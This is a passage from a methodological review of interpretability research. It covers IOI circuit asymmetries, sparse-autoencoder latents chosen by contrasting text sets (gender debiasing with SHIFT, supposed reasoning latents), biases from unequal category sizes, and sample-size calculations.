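In Qwen2.5-7B, either circuit worked almost equally well on both orders. In GPT-2 small, the BABA circuit worked nearly as well on ABBA prompts as the ABBA circuit did, but the ABBA circuit lost 0.33 on BABA prompts. A slower method that tested each edge directly gave the same asymmetry. Circuit size cannot explain the asymmetry, because every circuit kept 5 per cent of the edges. The BABA circuit seems to contain most of the edges needed for ABBA prompts, plus some needed only for BABA prompts.

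The overlap between circuits is less informative. In GPT-2 small, circuits for ABBA, BABA and passive sentences had an average Jaccard index of 0.57. Circuits extracted from two halves of the same variant's prompts had an index of 0.58, so using a different set of prompts can change a circuit's edges about as much as using a different sentence structure.

Pooling the two name orders hid one circuit's low score on ABBA prompts. The circuit that Rai, Geva and Yao extracted from pooled prompts in GPT-2 small scored 0.73 on the pooled test set, but 0.76 on BABA prompts and only 0.40 on ABBA prompts. If both orders had equal weight, the pooled score would be about 0.58. All seven circuits they tested on these prompts had a pooled score within 0.03 of their BABA score. ABBA prompts apparently had little weight in the pool, either because there were few of them or because corrupting them changed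 the model's output less.

Wang and colleagues provide evidence that the two name orders share a mechanism. They replaced the output of the S-inhibition heads with their output on a prompt with the first two names swapped, turning ABBA into BABA or the reverse. The logit difference fell from 3.55 to −0.99, so the wrong name had the higher logit. If each order had its own S-inhibition heads, the swap should have weakened the preference for the right name without reversing it. The reversal suggests that the same heads encode the position of the repeated name in both orders, and that only the position they encode changes.

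Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024), in *Interpreting Attention Layer Outputs with Sparse Autoencoders*, identified this position information. They found three latents in layer 5 that affected the answer and responded to whether the repeated name had first appeared before or after "and". To test this, they replaced the outputs of layers 5 and 6 with those from prompts that had different names and extra text but kept the repeated name on the same side of "and". The model kept 93 per cent of its logit difference. When they changed only the word "and" to "alongside", it kept 43 per cent.

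This offers another reading of the forum note's BABA latent. The repeated name comes before "and" in BABA prompts and after it in ABBA prompts. A latent that is active only in BABA prompts may therefore represent one of two values in a mechanism that handles both orders. The latent would still be specific to BABA, but it would not show that BABA prompts have a separate circuit.

*Transformers converge to invariant algorithmic cores* (2026) reports a search in six language models for a core, a small set of directions in the activations that the answer depends on. The prompts came in pairs that differed only in which name was repeated, so each pair had one ABBA and one BABA prompt. Removing the core reduced the AUC to between 0.52 and 0.55 (0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect), while removing random directions left it at 1. Both orders therefore seem to depend on the same core, although the models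 could use a different route to it for each order.

For GPT-2 small, the results fit a largely shared mechanism with an extra part for BABA prompts. The same S-inhibition heads output the position of the repeated name in both orders, and the "second item" signal could be the part that the ABBA circuit lacks. This could be tested directly by adding the edges that carry that signal to the ABBA circuit and running it on BABA prompts again. The missing signal would explain the asymmetry if the score rose from 0.52 to near 0.85, but not if it barely changed.

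## Gender, profession and reasoning: latents picked by contrasting two sets of texts

The BABA latent came from a study of one narrow task. Many researchers instead take two sets of texts that differ in some property, compare how thousands of latents respond to them, and name the latents that differ most after that property. This method can select latents that respond to any difference between the two sets, even a handful of words. This seems to have happened with latents that researchers had linked to reasoning. The same problem makes a well-known success in removing gender bias from a classifier less informative than it looked.

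### Ranking latents by contrast

A sparse autoencoder gives each latent a direction in the model's activations. It approximates an activation x as

x ≈ b + f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + …,

where b is a constant, v₁ is the direction of the first latent and f₁ is how active that latent is. Training minimises the error of this approximation plus a penalty on the f values, so most latents are inactive on any given token. Researchers hope that each latent will then correspond to something a person can recognise, such as words about nursing.

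To find latents for a property, researchers run the model on texts with and without it and rank the latents by the difference. A common measure is Cohen's d:

d = (mean activation on one set − mean activation on the other) / standard deviation within the sets.

By convention, a difference of 0.8 is large. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (Ma, Liang and colleagues, 2026) used this ranking, taking each latent's highest activation in a 64-token excerpt.

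Suppose a latent responds only to the word "wait", activating at 1 in excerpts that contain it and 0 in the rest. If the word occurs in 30 per cent of reasoning excerpts and 2 per cent of others, the standard deviation is about 0.34 and d is 0.28/0.34, or about 0.83. The top 100 latents in Ma and colleagues' main experiments had an average d between 0.68 and 1.04, depending on the model and dataset. A latent that detects one fairly common word would therefore have a d similar to theirs.

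### Male professors and female nurses

In *Sparse Feature Circuits*, Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024) tested whether circuits made of latents could help remove an unwanted signal from a classifier. They trained the classifier on biographies from the Bias in Bios dataset to tell professors from nurses. All the professors in the training set were men and all the nurses were women.

| | Professor | Nurse |
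|---|---|---|
| **Male** | In the training set | None |
| **Female** | None | In the training set |

The biographies include no female professors or male nurses, so labels for gender and for profession would sort them identically. A latent that responds to "she" and one that responds to "nursing" therefore get the same score in any ranking if both are active equally often. Telling the two latents apart requires a biography of a female professor or a male nurse, or knowing that "she" indicates gender and "nursing" a profession.

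The same ambiguity applied to the classifier, which averaged the activations of Pythia-70M over each biography and computed a weighted sum. On a test set with equal numbers of all four groups, its answers matched profession 61.9 per cent of the time and gender 87.4 per cent. For a male professor or a female nurse, an answer is right about both properties or wrong about both, so the gap of 25.5 points must come from the female professors and male nurses. They make up half the test set, which means the classifier's answers matched gender in about three-quarters of their biographies.

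Other classifiers trained on the same kind of ambiguous data relied on gender and profession to different degrees. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders on Targeted Concept Erasure Tasks*, trained one on Gemma-2-2B that scored 86 per cent for profession and 64 per cent for gender. In a later round of the original experiment, a classifier trained on the same model scored 67.7 per cent for profession and 81.9 per cent for gender. Karvonen and colleagues found that the training batch size affected how much a classifier relied on gender.

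### How SHIFT uses human judgement

Marks and colleagues call their method SHIFT, for Spurious Human-interpretable Feature Trimming ("feature" here means a latent). It has four steps:

1. Estimate how much the classifier's performance on the training biographies would change if each latent were zero, and keep the latents with large effects. This gave 67 latents from many parts of the model.
2. Read the web text on which each latent is most active, and check which words become more or less likely without it. The researchers judged 55 of the 67 irrelevant to profession.
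3. Set those 55 latents to zero.
4. If necessary, retrain the classifier on the same biographies with the 55 latents still at zero.

One latent they removed responded to female-related words in women's biographies and made "husband" and "née" more likely. One they kept responded to "RN" and "nurse". The first step cannot separate these two kinds of latent, for the same reason that a ranking cannot, so the separation depends on the second step, in which a person who knows what the words mean reads the examples.

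| Classifier | Profession accuracy | Gender accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| 55 latents removed | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| 55 latents removed, then retrained | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| Trained on all four groups | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

The worst group is whichever of the four has the lowest profession accuracy. If a classifier ignores gender, its predictions should match gender about 50 per cent of the time, and the retrained classifier came close to that.

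People chose which latents to remove without seeing gender labels from the balanced set, and they did as well as a method that used those labels. When Marks and colleagues used the labels to pick the 55 latents that contributed most to predicting gender, removing them gave a profession accuracy of 88.5 per cent, the same as removing the latents people had chosen. Removing 55 random latents changed almost nothing.

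### Ten latents at the embedding

The embedding is the list of numbers a model assigns to each token before any attention head or MLP block acts. A latent at this stage can encode which token is present but nothing about its context. Ten of the 55 removed latents were embedding latents, and an informal replication tested them separately.

| Latents removed | Profession accuracy | Worst group |
|---|---|---|
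| All 55 | 88.5% | 76% |
| The 10 at the embedding | 85.6% | 72.3% |
| The other 45 | 84% | 58.5% |

Removing the ten embedding latents alone gave about nine-tenths of the improvement. Karvonen and colleagues had found much the same. Their accuracy rose from 59 per cent to 86 per cent when they removed latents only at the embedding, to 84 per cent when they removed them only at the later stages, and to 88 per cent when they did both.

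The replication also tried a method that needs no latents, deleting gendered pronouns and titles from the biographies and training a new classifier on the same two groups. With activations from an early layer, the classifier reached 93.7 per cent accuracy, and 89.2 per cent on its worst group, about as good as SHIFT with retraining. With activations from the layer Marks and colleagues used, it reached 86.5 per cent.

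This does not undermine the finding that SHIFT made the classifier stop following gender, but it removes the reason for thinking that the task required a circuit. The 45 later latents do not show that the model represents gender as more than a set of words, because later layers still carry information about which words occurred. With a newer type of sparse autoencoder, Karvonen and colleagues reached 90 per cent by removing latents at a single point late in the model, rather than in several layers.

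One defence of the circuit found by Marks and colleagues is that the follow-up confirms it. Short biographies reveal gender mostly through pronouns, names and titles, so an accurate account of this classifier should consist largely of latents that detect such words. Marks and colleagues themselves reported that many latents in the circuit simply detect gendered pronouns or names.

The defence works for a claim about this classifier, but it does not support the broader hope that SHIFT can separate concepts that no short list of words captures. SHIFT has one advantage over deleting words: reading the latents may reveal an unwanted signal that nobody suspected. Experiments are needed to show whether it also works where deletion fails. Karvonen and colleagues applied an automated version to Amazon reviews, where the type of product was entangled with whether the review was positive. Those reviews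 would be a better place to compare the two methods, since a disappointed customer can write "not as good as the old one" without using a negative adjective.

### Latents that respond to reasoning text

Several research groups have contrasted text in which a model reasons step by step with other text, and interpreted the top-ranked latents as representing reasoning. Ma and colleagues tested this interpretation in six language models. They compared 1,000 excerpts of reasoning text with 1,000 excerpts of general web text. The reasoning excerpts came from worked solutions to hard mathematics problems or, in a second dataset, from explained answers to general questions, so the sets being compared differed in topic and format as well as in reasoning.

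The latents selected with the two reasoning datasets were mostly different. In the Gemma-3 models, 11 to 32 of the top 100 latents appeared on both lists, depending on the model and layer. Latents that track reasoning in general should rank highly with either dataset, so the small overlap is evidence against that interpretation even before individual latents are tested.

### Inserting a few typical words

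For each latent, Ma and colleagues found the tokens in the reasoning texts that activated it most. They inserted three of these tokens, or one or two short phrases, into excerpts of web text. If the latent represents reasoning, a few inserted words should not activate it. They tried eight ways of inserting the words, compared 500 altered excerpts with 500 unaltered ones for each, and used the strongest result. The table gives the range across layers and datasets.

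| Model | Latents that responded (d of 0.2 or more) | Latents with a large response (d of 0.8 or more) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B | 72–90% | 39–66% |
| Gemma-3-12B | 45–83% | 23–54% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 59–77% | 25–46% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 67–83% | 26–37% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 43–46% | 6–8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 43–56% | 1–2% |

Ma and colleagues summarise the results as 45 to 90 per cent, but that range covers only the first three models. In the Gemma-2 models, fewer latents responded and most of the responses were weak. Ma and colleagues also tried two other ranking measures in one configuration, but neither solved the problem: 95 and 96 per cent of the chosen latents responded, compared with 90 per cent under Cohen's d.

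Counting the best of eight methods makes little difference with samples this large. The standard error of d is about 0.063, so an unaffected latent would reach 0.2 by chance less than once in a hundred times, even with eight attempts. The comparison with unaltered text is a bigger weakness, because it does not control for the disruption caused by inserting any three words into a passage. Inserting unrelated words in the same places would show how much of the response was due to that disruption.

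For a typical latent in layer 22 of Gemma-3-12B, the inserted words seem to explain only part of the difference between the two sets of texts. The insertions raised the latents' median activation from 26 to 69, compared with 144 on reasoning text. The mean rose from 417 to 550, close to the 558 on reasoning text, but a few latents with huge activations dominate the means.

### Searching for counterexamples

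In the three main models, Ma and colleagues examined 248 latents that had not responded to the insertions. They gave another language model, Gemini 3 Pro, examples of text that activated each latent and asked it to guess the pattern. It then wrote two kinds of counterexample:

- texts without reasoning that contained the pattern, which counted if the latent rose above half its highest activation on the original reasoning texts;
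- paraphrases of reasoning that avoided the pattern, which counted if the latent stayed below a twentieth of that highest activation.

The search stopped after three counterexamples of each kind or after ten rounds. None of the 248 latents qualified as a genuine reasoning latent, and neither did any of 117 more in the other three models.

One latent in Gemma-3-4B responded to sentences that state a purpose and then list steps. It was active on directions for tourists visiting a ruined temple, but not on a paraphrased explanation of how a model captions images. Another latent responded to words such as "separately" and "individually", including in advice on packing china.

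If the test is sound and the latents are independent, finding no genuine reasoning latents among 248 suggests that fewer than about 1.2 per cent are genuine. But the study had no latent known to track reasoning as a positive control, of the kind Makou and colleagues built, so nobody knows how often the search would reject a genuine one. The same language model also wrote the counterexamples and made the final judgement. Some of its counterexamples are debatable, since packing china in a sensible order involves planning, arguably a form of reasoning. Some of the paraphrases also summarise the method instead of working through the problem.

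A small steering experiment adds little evidence. Ma and colleagues strengthened three top-ranked latents in Gemma-3-12B and describe the effect on test scores as minimal or harmful. One of the latents cut accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, from 37.9 to 13.6 per cent. But they added each latent at twice its highest normal activation, and a disturbance that large could damage a model's answers whatever the latent represents.

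They limit their conclusion to single latents chosen by contrasting two sets of texts. A model could still spread its reasoning over many latents, or a latent could respond partly to reasoning and partly to words.

### Why a single word has an advantage

Ma and colleagues also give a mathematical reason to expect word detectors. In their simplified model, an activation during reasoning has two parts. One is a cue, such as the word "wait", which always points in the same direction. The other varies with content and wording and is spread over many directions. The penalty in a sparse autoencoder shrinks every coefficient by a fixed amount and sets any coefficient smaller than that to zero.

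Suppose both parts have a typical size of 1 and the penalty subtracts 0.2. The cue word keeps a coefficient of 0.8, or 64 per cent of its squared size. If the other part is spread over four directions, its coefficients are typically about 0.5, and about half of its squared size remains. If it is spread over 100 directions, its coefficients are typically about 0.1, so most become zero and only about 1 per cent of its squared size remains. The autoencoder can therefore represent the cue word well and lose nearly everything else that happens during reasoning.

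One premise of the argument is that reasoning is spread out and the cue is not. The argument explains how word detectors could dominate a ranking, and the evidence that they often do comes from the insertion tests.

### Good reasoning or finished answers

Contrasting good reasoning with bad reasoning avoids the comparison with web text, but has a similar problem. In *Reward-Informed Sparse Autoencoders and the Solution-Completeness Confound*, Nagilla, Manta and colleagues (2026) selected 1,000 high-scoring and 1,000 low-scoring solutions that a language model had written during reinforcement learning, a form of training that scores each attempt. They then trained a sparse autoencoder on Llama-3.1-8B's activations for these texts.

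The latents that best separated the groups formed two clusters with a silhouette score of 0.79, where 1 means fully separate and 0 means overlapping. With all 16,384 latents, the score was 0.005. The high score is partly circular because the researchers chose latents that separated these solutions, then measured the separation on the same solutions. An autoencoder trained on ordinary text had no latents that met their selection threshold.

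The good and bad solutions also differed in format and length. A boxed final answer appeared in 99 per cent of the good solutions and 69 per cent of the bad ones, and the median length was 1,211 words for good solutions and 453 for bad ones. A simple classifier that used only word frequencies, not the model's activations, separated the groups with an AUROC of 0.84. Three signs of a finished solution (its length, a boxed answer and a properly closed reasoning section) gave an AUROC of 0.70 by themselves.

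Nagilla and colleagues conclude that the latents mostly reflect whether a solution is complete, but their figures support a weaker claim. The 0.70 has a margin of 0.20 either way, and the word-frequency classifier still reached 0.83 after they removed the words that mark a finished answer. Other vocabulary therefore separates the groups, and some of it could reflect better reasoning. Comparing only solutions with a boxed answer would be a more direct test, and would still leave about 990 good solutions and 690 bad ones. If the latents separated those equally well, missing answers could not explain the separation.

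## Scores that change with the size of the category

Well-matched categories can still give a false result if one has more examples than the other. A difference between two mean scores avoids this problem, but many studies report measures that can change with the number of examples alone, such as a classifier's accuracy, the length of a direction, the score of the best head or the share of a unit's activity that falls in one category.

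### Twelve presses of one button and three of the other

An example from brain imaging shows how averaging can create a difference. *The Same Analysis Approach* (Görgen, Hebart and colleagues, 2018) analysed scans of 17 people who pressed buttons with their left or right index finger. Each person completed six runs, and the analysis used 12 left presses and 3 right presses from each run. It averaged the presses of each kind within a run, which gave six left patterns and six right patterns per person. The analysis then trained a linear classifier on five runs and tested it on the sixth, leaving out each run in turn. The equal numbers of patterns seemed to remove the imbalance.

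These scans measure blood flow, which responds to brain activity after about four seconds. The classifier should therefore have done no better than chance in the first two seconds, and later it should have succeeded mainly in areas that control movement. Instead, it beat chance across large parts of the brain within two seconds of the press.

To find the cause, Görgen and colleagues ran the same analysis on 10,000 sets of random numbers. The final significance test gave a positive result in 33 per cent of them, instead of the intended 5 per cent. When they averaged equal numbers of left and right presses, the rate fell to 5.4 per cent. In the real scans, the same change removed the early effect and shrank the later one to movement and sensory areas.

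The problem was that averages of fewer presses are noisier. If single presses have a standard deviation of σ, an average of 12 left presses has a standard deviation of σ/√12, or 0.29σ, and an average of 3 right presses has one of σ/√3, or 0.58σ. Suppose both kinds of press have a true mean of zero, and a linear classifier assigns each new pattern to the nearer of the two training means. The right-press training mean is usually further from zero because it is noisier. If it is 0.26σ and the left-press mean is zero, the boundary is at 0.13σ. New left averages fall on the correct side 67 per cent of the time and new right averages 41 per cent, so overall accuracy is 54 per cent. Sometimes the left mean is further from zero and accuracy drops below 50 per cent, but this is less common.

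An advantage of four points is small, but its cause is present in every participant, so recruiting more people makes the false result more statistically significant. Görgen and colleagues distinguish this case, where averaging created the difference in spread, from one where the difference was already in the data. If single right presses produced more variable activity, the classifier would have found a real difference, though not one in the mean response.

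The same could happen with a probe, a linear classifier trained on a network's activations. If a researcher averages activations over 12 sentences for each common word and 3 for each rare word, the probe may distinguish rare words from common ones even if their mean activations are the same. Using 3 sentences for every word would prevent this.

Categories of equal size can also become unequal when an analysis splits the data. Görgen and colleagues cite a classifier that ignores its input and always picks the more common category in its training data. With 20 examples of each category, holding out one example for testing leaves 19 training examples from its own category and 20 from the other. The classifier is wrong every time, so its accuracy is zero instead of 50 per cent.

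### Small categories get longer directions

Researchers often represent a category by the mean of its activation vectors, and a feature by the difference between two such means. Noise makes these vectors longer. If m is the mean of n independent examples and μ is the true mean, the expected squared length of m is

E‖m‖² = ‖μ‖² + tr(Σ)/n,

where tr(Σ) is the sum of the variances of all the coordinates. The extra term appears because squaring turns errors in both directions into positive numbers, so they cannot cancel. For a difference between two means, each category adds its own term.

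Suppose activations have 1,000 coordinates, each with a variance of 1, and the true mean has a length of 5. The table shows the cosine between the estimate and the true mean, which is 1 if they point in the same direction and 0 if they are perpendicular.

| Examples | Typical length of the estimate | Cosine with the true direction |
|---|---|---|
| 14 | 9.8 | 0.51 |
| 35 | 7.3 | 0.68 |
| 500 | 5.2 | 0.96 |

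A researcher who compares vector lengths will conclude that the model represents the smaller category more strongly. Scaling all the vectors to the same length reverses the bias, because the small category's vector then contains less of the true direction and steering with it will probably have a weaker effect.

The noise also affects a measure of consistency from *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, which divides the length of individual activation differences by the length of their mean. In the datasets where steering worked worst, this ratio averaged more than 4. If the differences had no common direction, the ratio would be about √n, which is 4 for 16 examples and 22 for 500. A ratio of 4 would therefore be evidence of a shared direction with 500 examples, but could be pure noise with 16.

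A common shortcut makes a vector's length depend on category size even without noise. According to *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors* (2025), researchers without matched examples often subtract the mean of the full dataset from the mean of the examples that show a behaviour. The full dataset includes those examples, so if they make up a share p of it, the resulting vector is (1 − p) times the difference between the means of the examples with and without the behaviour. If that difference has length 10, the vector has length 5 for a behaviour in half the data and 9.5 for one in 5 per cent of the data. Subtracting the mean of the examples without the behaviour avoids this.

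Adding examples to only one side has limited value. In *On the Variability of Concept Activation Vectors*, Wenkmann and Garreau (2025) studied directions that separate examples of a concept, such as stripes, from random examples. As they increased the number of random examples from 10 to 300, the variance of the direction fell roughly in inverse proportion to that number for images, text and tables. But their main analysis kept the concept examples fixed, and a concept in one widely used image collection has only about 50. A direction can therefore stay nearly the same between runs and still contain all the noise from those 50 examples.

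Wenkmann and Garreau also found that one popular score often stops getting more stable as N grows. The score is the share of a class's inputs for which moving along the concept direction would raise the model's output for that class. If an input is almost insensitive to the concept, tiny errors in the direction determine whether it is counted. Averaging the score over several independent sets of random examples does reduce the variation.

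Neuroscientists correct the excess length by splitting the data and estimating the difference between two categories separately in each part (Diedrichsen, Provost and Zareamoghaddam, 2016, *On the distribution of cross-validated Mahalanobis distances*). With two halves, they multiply the two estimates coordinate by coordinate and add the products. The errors in the halves are independent, so their products average to zero. The resulting squared distance is therefore right on average, though it can be negative when the true distance is near zero.

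*Improved cross-validated distances for multivariate pattern analysis* (Caplette and Lippé, 2026) discusses another correction, which subtracts the average squared distance within categories from the average between them. This removes the bias without discarding data. Neither method fully corrects correlations or cosines, which noise pulls towards zero. In the example above, two categories with the same true mean would have a cosine of about 0.47 if both had 35 examples, but only 0.35 if one had 14.

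### The best of 144 heads

A head's mean patching score is right on average even in a small category, but the highest of many mean scores tends to overestimate that head's effect. Suppose none of a model's 144 heads has any effect, and scores on single pairs have a standard deviation of 0.3. The standard error of each head's mean is 0.3/√14, which is 0.080, in a category of 14 pairs, and 0.051 in a category of 35. If the heads' errors are independent and follow a bell curve, the highest mean will be about 2.6 standard errors above zero, which is 0.21 with 14 pairs and 0.13 with 35. The smaller category therefore appears to have a stronger specialised head, even though neither category has one.

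A fixed threshold has a similar effect. If a researcher keeps every head that scores above 0.15, about four useless heads will pass in a category with 14 pairs. In a category with 35 pairs, one will pass in only about one study in five. The smaller category therefore seems to have a larger circuit. Makou and colleagues avoided this by using equal batches for rare and common words.

Errors in a real model are partly shared between heads, which reduces the inflation. The DNA basecaller also had 144 heads and groups of 14 and 35 pairs, and its smaller group scored higher. Selection could have widened the gap between the top heads, but it cannot explain higher scores throughout the network.

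The remedy is to choose the head using half the pairs and score it on the other half. A head with no effect then scores zero on average, however many heads the researcher searched. With 14 pairs, though, only seven remain for scoring, and the standard error rises to 0.11. Correcting for multiple comparisons controls how often a head with no effect passes the test, but it does not lower the chosen head's inflated score.

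### Precision depends on how common the category is

Researchers often name a unit after a category of inputs that activate it. Precision is the share of all the inputs activating the unit that belong to that category. Suppose a unit is active on 90 per cent of inputs in the category (its hit rate) and on 5 per cent of all others (its false-alarm rate). The table shows its scores when the category makes up different shares of the data. F1 combines precision with the hit rate, and the correlation is between the unit being active and the input belonging to the category.

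| Category's share of the data | Precision | F1 | Correlation | Hit rate minus false-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 0.92 | 0.85 | 0.85 |
| 10% | 67% | 0.77 | 0.75 | 0.85 |
| 1% | 15% | 0.26 | 0.36 | 0.85 |

The unit is the same in every row. A precision of 95 per cent is correct for a balanced test set, but if the category makes up 1 per cent of ordinary text, most of the text that activates the unit there will be outside the category.

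Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, found that common measures can greatly overstate how selective a unit is. They tested AlexNet, an image classifier, on 721,536 photographs that it had classified correctly. An earlier definition counts a unit as an object detector if more than 75 per cent of the 60 images that activate it most show the same object. One unit scored 98 per cent because 59 of its top 60 images showed monarch butterflies. But those 59 were under 5 per cent of the 1,241 monarch butterfly images in the data, and the unit did not activate at all on 72 of the others.

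A lower threshold finds more butterflies but also admits many more other images. At the threshold with the largest gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, the AlexNet unit's hit rate was 82 points higher, so it separated butterflies from other images quite well. Even so, about 99 per cent of the images above that threshold showed something else. Gale and colleagues are right that nobody could use the unit alone to find butterflies, but that is largely because butterflies were only 0.17 per cent of the photographs. On the same data, 97 per cent of the images selected by the unit in the table would also show something else.

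Looking at only the top 60 images also makes the score depend on category size. A category with 40 images can make up at most two-thirds of those 60, so no unit could qualify as its detector.

A stricter definition requires every member of the category to activate the unit more than any other input does. Gale, Martin and Bowers (2018), in *When and where do feed-forward neural networks learn localist representations?*, used this kind of definition to count selective units in small networks trained on ten categories. They found more of these units when each category had fewer examples, and suggested that learning a shortcut may then be more efficient for the network.

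The definition is also easier to meet with fewer examples. Suppose a unit's activations have a standard deviation of 1 and are 5 higher on average for its category. With 10 members and 90 other inputs, the lowest member is typically about 1 above the highest other input, so the unit meets the definition. With 100 members and 900 others, the lowest member is typically 0.7 below the highest other input, so the unit doesn't meet it. The researchers changed the number of training examples and the number of test inputs together, so either change could explain their result. Testing every network on the same number of inputs would help separate the two.

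### Neurons that take the label of the larger class

Labeling a neuron by its total activity for each class can give the wrong label when the classes differ in size. In *Neural Population Decoding and Imbalanced Multi-Omic Datasets For Cancer Subtype Diagnosis*, Kent, Bagheriye and Kwisthout (2024) used a spiking neural network, whose neurons communicate in discrete pulses. They labeled each of its 100 output neurons with the class that produced the most spikes in total. Their breast cancer data had only 66 examples of the rarer class for every 1,000 of the other, so a neuron had to fire more than 15 times as much per example for the rarer class to get that class's label. All 100 neurons got the label of the larger class.

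When Kent and colleagues repeated examples of the rarer class to make the classes more equal, the ratio of the neurons' labels shifted with the ratio of the classes, with a correlation of 0.93 for breast cancer and 0.88 for kidney cancer. They retrained the network each time, so some neurons may really have changed what they responded to, but the labelling rule alone would produce a shift in the same direction. Dividing each total by the number of examples in the class would remove the rule's bias.

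Kent and colleagues also found that predictions stayed more accurate when they averaged spikes over the neurons with each label instead of adding them up. However, averaging doesn't correct the labels themselves, and it can't give the rarer label a score if no neuron has that label.

Very small samples make the labels look more accurate too. If a researcher labels neurons using one test input and then scores the network on that same input, every neuron that fired has the right label and the accuracy is 100 per cent. Kent and colleagues showed this with an untrained network, whose apparent accuracy fell as the test set grew. The labels should come from data that is not used for scoring.

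### Two checks for an explanation

*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) uses two checks to test 18 scores for judging whether a description fits a unit. Suppose a unit responds to all dogs and nothing else. The first check removes the label "dog" from half the dog pictures, which makes the description too narrow, like "poodle". The second adds the label to an equal number of other pictures, which makes it too broad, like "animal". A reliable score should fall in both cases.

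Only five scores passed: correlation, cosine, F1, the Jaccard index, and the area under the precision-recall curve. Most failures occurred when the feature was rare. For a perfect unit, the second check lowers F1 by a third regardless of the category's size. It lowers accuracy by 0.1 if the feature is in 10 per cent of inputs, but by only 0.001 if it is in 0.1 per cent, because almost all inputs still have neither the label nor any activity.

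A score computed only on the most active inputs fails the second check at any category size. Every picture that activates the dog unit shows an animal, so "animal" scores as well as "dog". Oikarinen and colleagues call this score recall, although it is precision in the sense used above. Adding a few random inputs does not solve the problem. When they used 25 highly active inputs and 25 random ones, correlation failed, although it had passed on the full data. If the feature is in 1 per cent of inputs, the check adds wrong labels to about 1 per cent of the others, so 25 random inputs will usually include none of the wrongly labelled ones.

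The difference in mean activation fails the first check for rare features. If a unit that responds to all dogs is labeled "poodle", all the poodles activate it, and the other dogs barely raise the average over the many remaining pictures. The difference is still an unbiased estimate of how much more active the unit is on poodles than on everything else, but a large difference does not show that "poodle" is the right description.

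F1 and correlation pass both checks, but both fell in the earlier table when the category became rarer, so they are not comparable between categories. Category size does not affect AUROC or the gap between the hit rate and the false-alarm rate, but these two measures often fail to detect a description that is too narrow. A researcher should use one of them to compare categories, and a score that passes both checks to choose between descriptions of a single unit.

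### Equal subsamples and their cost

Equal sizes are necessary only for some scores. The table gives the usual effect of having fewer examples in a category, and a remedy.

| Score | Usual effect of fewer examples | Remedy |
|---|---|---|
| Difference between means, hit rate, false-alarm rate, AUROC | More variable, but no bias | None for bias |
| Length of a mean vector, distance between means | Too high | Multiply estimates from independent halves |
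| Best head, number of heads above a threshold | Too high | Choose heads on one half and score them on the other |
| Accuracy of a classifier trained on averages | Above chance if the averages contain unequal numbers | Average equal numbers |
| Cosine between mean vectors | Too low | Equal subsamples |
| Complete separation | Easier to achieve | Equal subsamples |
| Total activity | Too low | Divide by the number of examples |
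| Precision, F1, correlation with a label | Lower if the category is a smaller share of the data | Give each category the same share of its test set |

When the score is a difference between means, subsampling to equal group sizes reduces precision without any benefit. With groups of 35 and 14 pairs, it discards 21 pairs from the larger group, which raises the standard error of the difference from 0.32σ to 0.38σ and the minimum detectable difference from 0.89σ to 1.06σ.

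For scores that do need equal sizes, a researcher can recover some of the lost precision by drawing many random sets of 14 pairs from the larger group of 35, scoring each set and averaging the results. The average uses all 35 pairs but has the same bias as a score computed on 14.

If the examples in both categories vary equally, taking equal subsamples makes the bias the same in both. It doesn't remove the bias, so two mean vectors from 14 examples each will both still be too long. If one category is more variable, its vector will be longer at any given sample size.

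For any other score, a researcher can estimate the effect of size by pooling all 49 pairs, dividing them at random into groups of 35 and 14, and computing the score for each group. The average gap between the groups over a thousand such divisions is the gap that unequal size alone would produce.

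## How many examples a category needs

Two categories of equal size can both be too small. No single minimum works for every study, because the number of examples needed depends on how much the scores vary, how small a difference the researcher hopes to detect, how many components the study compares, and whether the examples are independent. A researcher who can quantify each of these can calculate the minimum for their study.

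### From the spread of scores to a number

If each category has n examples and both sets of scores have a standard deviation of σ, the difference between the means has a standard error of σ√(2/n). For an 80 per cent chance of passing the usual 5 per cent threshold, the true difference has to be 2.8 standard errors. Writing d for the true difference divided by σ gives

d = 2.8 × √(2/n), and therefore n = 2 × 2.8²/d² ≈ 15.7/d².

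In *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, Miller (2024) derives a more general formula for comparing two language models on a test. It reduces to this one when the two models' scores have equal variance and are uncorrelated.

For patching, Méloux and colleagues' measurements of edge effects suggest a coefficient of variation (the standard deviation divided by the absolute value of the mean) of about 0.5 for exact effects. It was often above 1 for edge attribution patching (EAP), a fast approximation that multiplies the change in an edge's activation by the output's sensitivity to small changes in that activation.

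If the coefficient of variation is 0.5, a difference of 20 per cent of the mean equals 0.4 standard deviations (0.2/0.5), and detecting it takes about 98 examples per category (15.7/0.4²). If the coefficient is 1, detecting the same difference takes about 392 examples per category.

| Difference to detect, as a share of the mean | Coefficient of 0.5 | Coefficient of 1 | Coefficient of 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
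| 50% | 16 | 63 | 251 |
| 20% | 98 | 392 | 1,570 |
| 10% | 392 | 1,570 | 6,279 |

EAP therefore needs about four times as many prompts as the exact method, but it still takes far less computation. The exact method runs the model twice for every edge on every prompt, or 6.4 million runs for 98 prompts and the 32,491 edges of GPT-2 small. EAP scores all the edges on a prompt in three passes. However, Méloux and colleagues found that EAP's average scores were generally lower than the exact effects, and more prompts would not correct that.

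These coefficients come from edges in one small model on two tasks, so a study of heads in another model needs its own pilot. The coefficient is also useless when a component's mean effect is near zero, because dividing by that mean makes it enormous. The researcher should then choose a difference in the units of the score and divide it by the standard deviation.

A large comparison category can only partly make up for a small one. At a coefficient of variation of 0.5, detecting a 20 per cent difference takes at least 49 examples in the smaller category, even with unlimited examples in the other. With the basecaller study's groups of 35 and 14 pairs, the smallest detectable difference was about 45 per cent of the mean.

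Pairing reduces the number. If each prompt appears once with the feature and once without it, and the two scores have a correlation of 0.5, the variance of the difference falls by half and 49 pairs are enough. (Miller puts the saving at a third in an example with this correlation, but the variances in the example give a half.)

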